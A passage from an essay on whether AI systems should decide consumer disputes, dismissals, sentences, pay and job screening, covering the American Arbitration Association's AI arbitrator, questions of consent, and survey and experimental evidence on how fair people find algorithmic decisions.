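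However, repeated mistakes are easier to correct. Once somebody finds the fault, the agency can list all 500 claimants and reopen their cases, which it could hardly do for the judges' scattered errors. This works only if the agency keeps good records and appeals don't go back to the same software.

### Four hard cases

A customer says a €900 washing machine was faulty, and the shop denies it. The local court has 1,000 such disputes waiting and hears about 330 a year, so the customer faces a three-year wait. In a case like this, the harm from delay outweighs most of the objections to letting an AI decide. If an AI decided all 1,000 disputes within weeks and 150 of the losing parties appealed to a judge, the court could hear the appeals in under six months. If half appealed, it would need about a year and a half. In those appeals, judges could still listen to people, make exceptions and develop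 the law. Confident people may appeal more often, so a judge should also recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

Since 2019, reports have circulated that Estonia was building a system like this for claims up to €7,000. Crootof repeats them, but Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it had no such project.

An employer that wants to dismiss someone doesn't face a three-year queue, so speed is a poor reason to automate the decision. The employee may know something that isn't in the software's data, for example that a manager had approved the absences it counted. A dismissal is also far more serious than a dispute over a washing machine, and the employee needs someone who can explain and reverse it. To keep decisions consistent, the employer could use software to show what happened to other people with similar records, but a manager should make the decision after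 hearing the employee.

The assumption of equal accuracy becomes hard to apply to a prison sentence. A court can find out whether someone reoffended, but no later event shows whether four years was the right punishment. A sentence also expresses blame, and a human hearing, mercy and answerability seem to matter most there. Stern (2024), an Australian appeal judge, describes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now.

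Inconsistency does great harm in sentencing too, because a defendant who gets a harsher judge can spend years longer in prison. One compromise is for the judge to write down a proposed sentence, then look at the AI's range for similar cases and explain any departure from it. The AI would help to reduce inconsistency, while the judge would still set the sentence.

The case for a human decider is weakest when a published formula sets raises, because the formula is the reason for the result and staff can check it. Employees mainly need a person when an input is wrong, such as an unfair performance rating. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing earnings, over 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker, although they rated people's decisions more favourably. The argument for a formula weakens if the software sets pay by predicting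 the least each worker will accept, because few employers would want to give that as the reason.

### The AI arbitrator and the job applicant

Consent might justify handing a decision to AI even when some of these objections apply. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, launched an "AI arbitrator" on November 3, 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes argued only in writing, and both parties have to opt in, according to the lawyer Dominic Sinnott. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past arbitration decisions in construction cases (Mayer Brown, 2025).

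The AI summarises the case, and the parties can comment on the summary. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, then checks the AI's draft award, changes it if necessary and issues it. The draft is therefore closer to advice than to a final decision, provided the arbitrator reviews it properly.

The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises that its AI arbitrator saves 20 to 25 percent in time and at least 35 percent in cost. These figures are projections or test results, because the association published them before the launch. The tool had still not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Quinn Emanuel attributes this partly to the need for both sides to agree to use the tool. Once a dispute has begun, a party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree.

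Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, asks whether English law should enforce the decision of a fully autonomous AI in a construction dispute. He argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment, so better technology alone would not settle the question. The parties' agreement to the procedure doesn't show that the state should enforce the result.

A job applicant's consent to AI screening is seldom comparable to a company's consent to AI arbitration. Either company in a construction dispute can refuse the AI arbitrator and still take its claim to a human one. An applicant who refuses AI screening may lose any chance of the job, while the employer loses one application out of 200. The applicant also rarely sees the AI's summary or gets a chance to correct it.

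Consent to an AI decision would mean more if applicants who refused got a human review with the same chance of success. Even in arbitration, consent can mean little, because the parties can agree in advance to let an AI decide. A large builder could put an AI arbitration clause in every contract it offers, and a small subcontractor might have to accept it to get the work.

### What people accept

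Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal procedures from 1 to 7. In each story, a man received an unfavorable decision, such as being denied bail. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether others could understand how the decision was made.

In the larger experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story, participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points less fair than the human judge. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30, with no clear difference in these gains between the algorithm and the judge. Together the gains are about as large as the gap, so an algorithm that offered both seemed about as fair as a judge who offered neither, though a judge who offered both was still rated fairer.

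An exploratory analysis suggests that participants preferred the human judge mainly because they expected the judge to decide more accurately and thoroughly, and less because they thought a person would understand John. If so, good evidence of an AI's accuracy might narrow the gap. The smaller experiment, with 1,710 people, found no significantly wider gap for a prison sentence than for a camera refund, though it could have missed a modest difference. Participants also read about somebody else's case, and may react differently to their own.

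Adding a person closes the fairness gap too easily. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. The gap disappeared overall when a human with the final say reviewed an algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, it only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

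Public distrust can also lead an authority to give up a better tool. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city returned to human decisions under community pressure and then found far fewer defective pipes.

The Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults about AI in hiring in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out. Seventy-one percent opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and 7 percent favoured it. About two-thirds wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help decide. Yet 47 percent thought AI would be better than people at evaluating all applicants in the same way, while 15 percent thought it would be worse. Many people apparently accept that AI would be more consistent but still don't want it to make the final decision.

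Those answers are four years old, and people may act differently when they face a real choice. At PSG, the recruitment firm in the Philippines, most applicants who chose between interviewers picked the AI, but they knew a person would make the decision.
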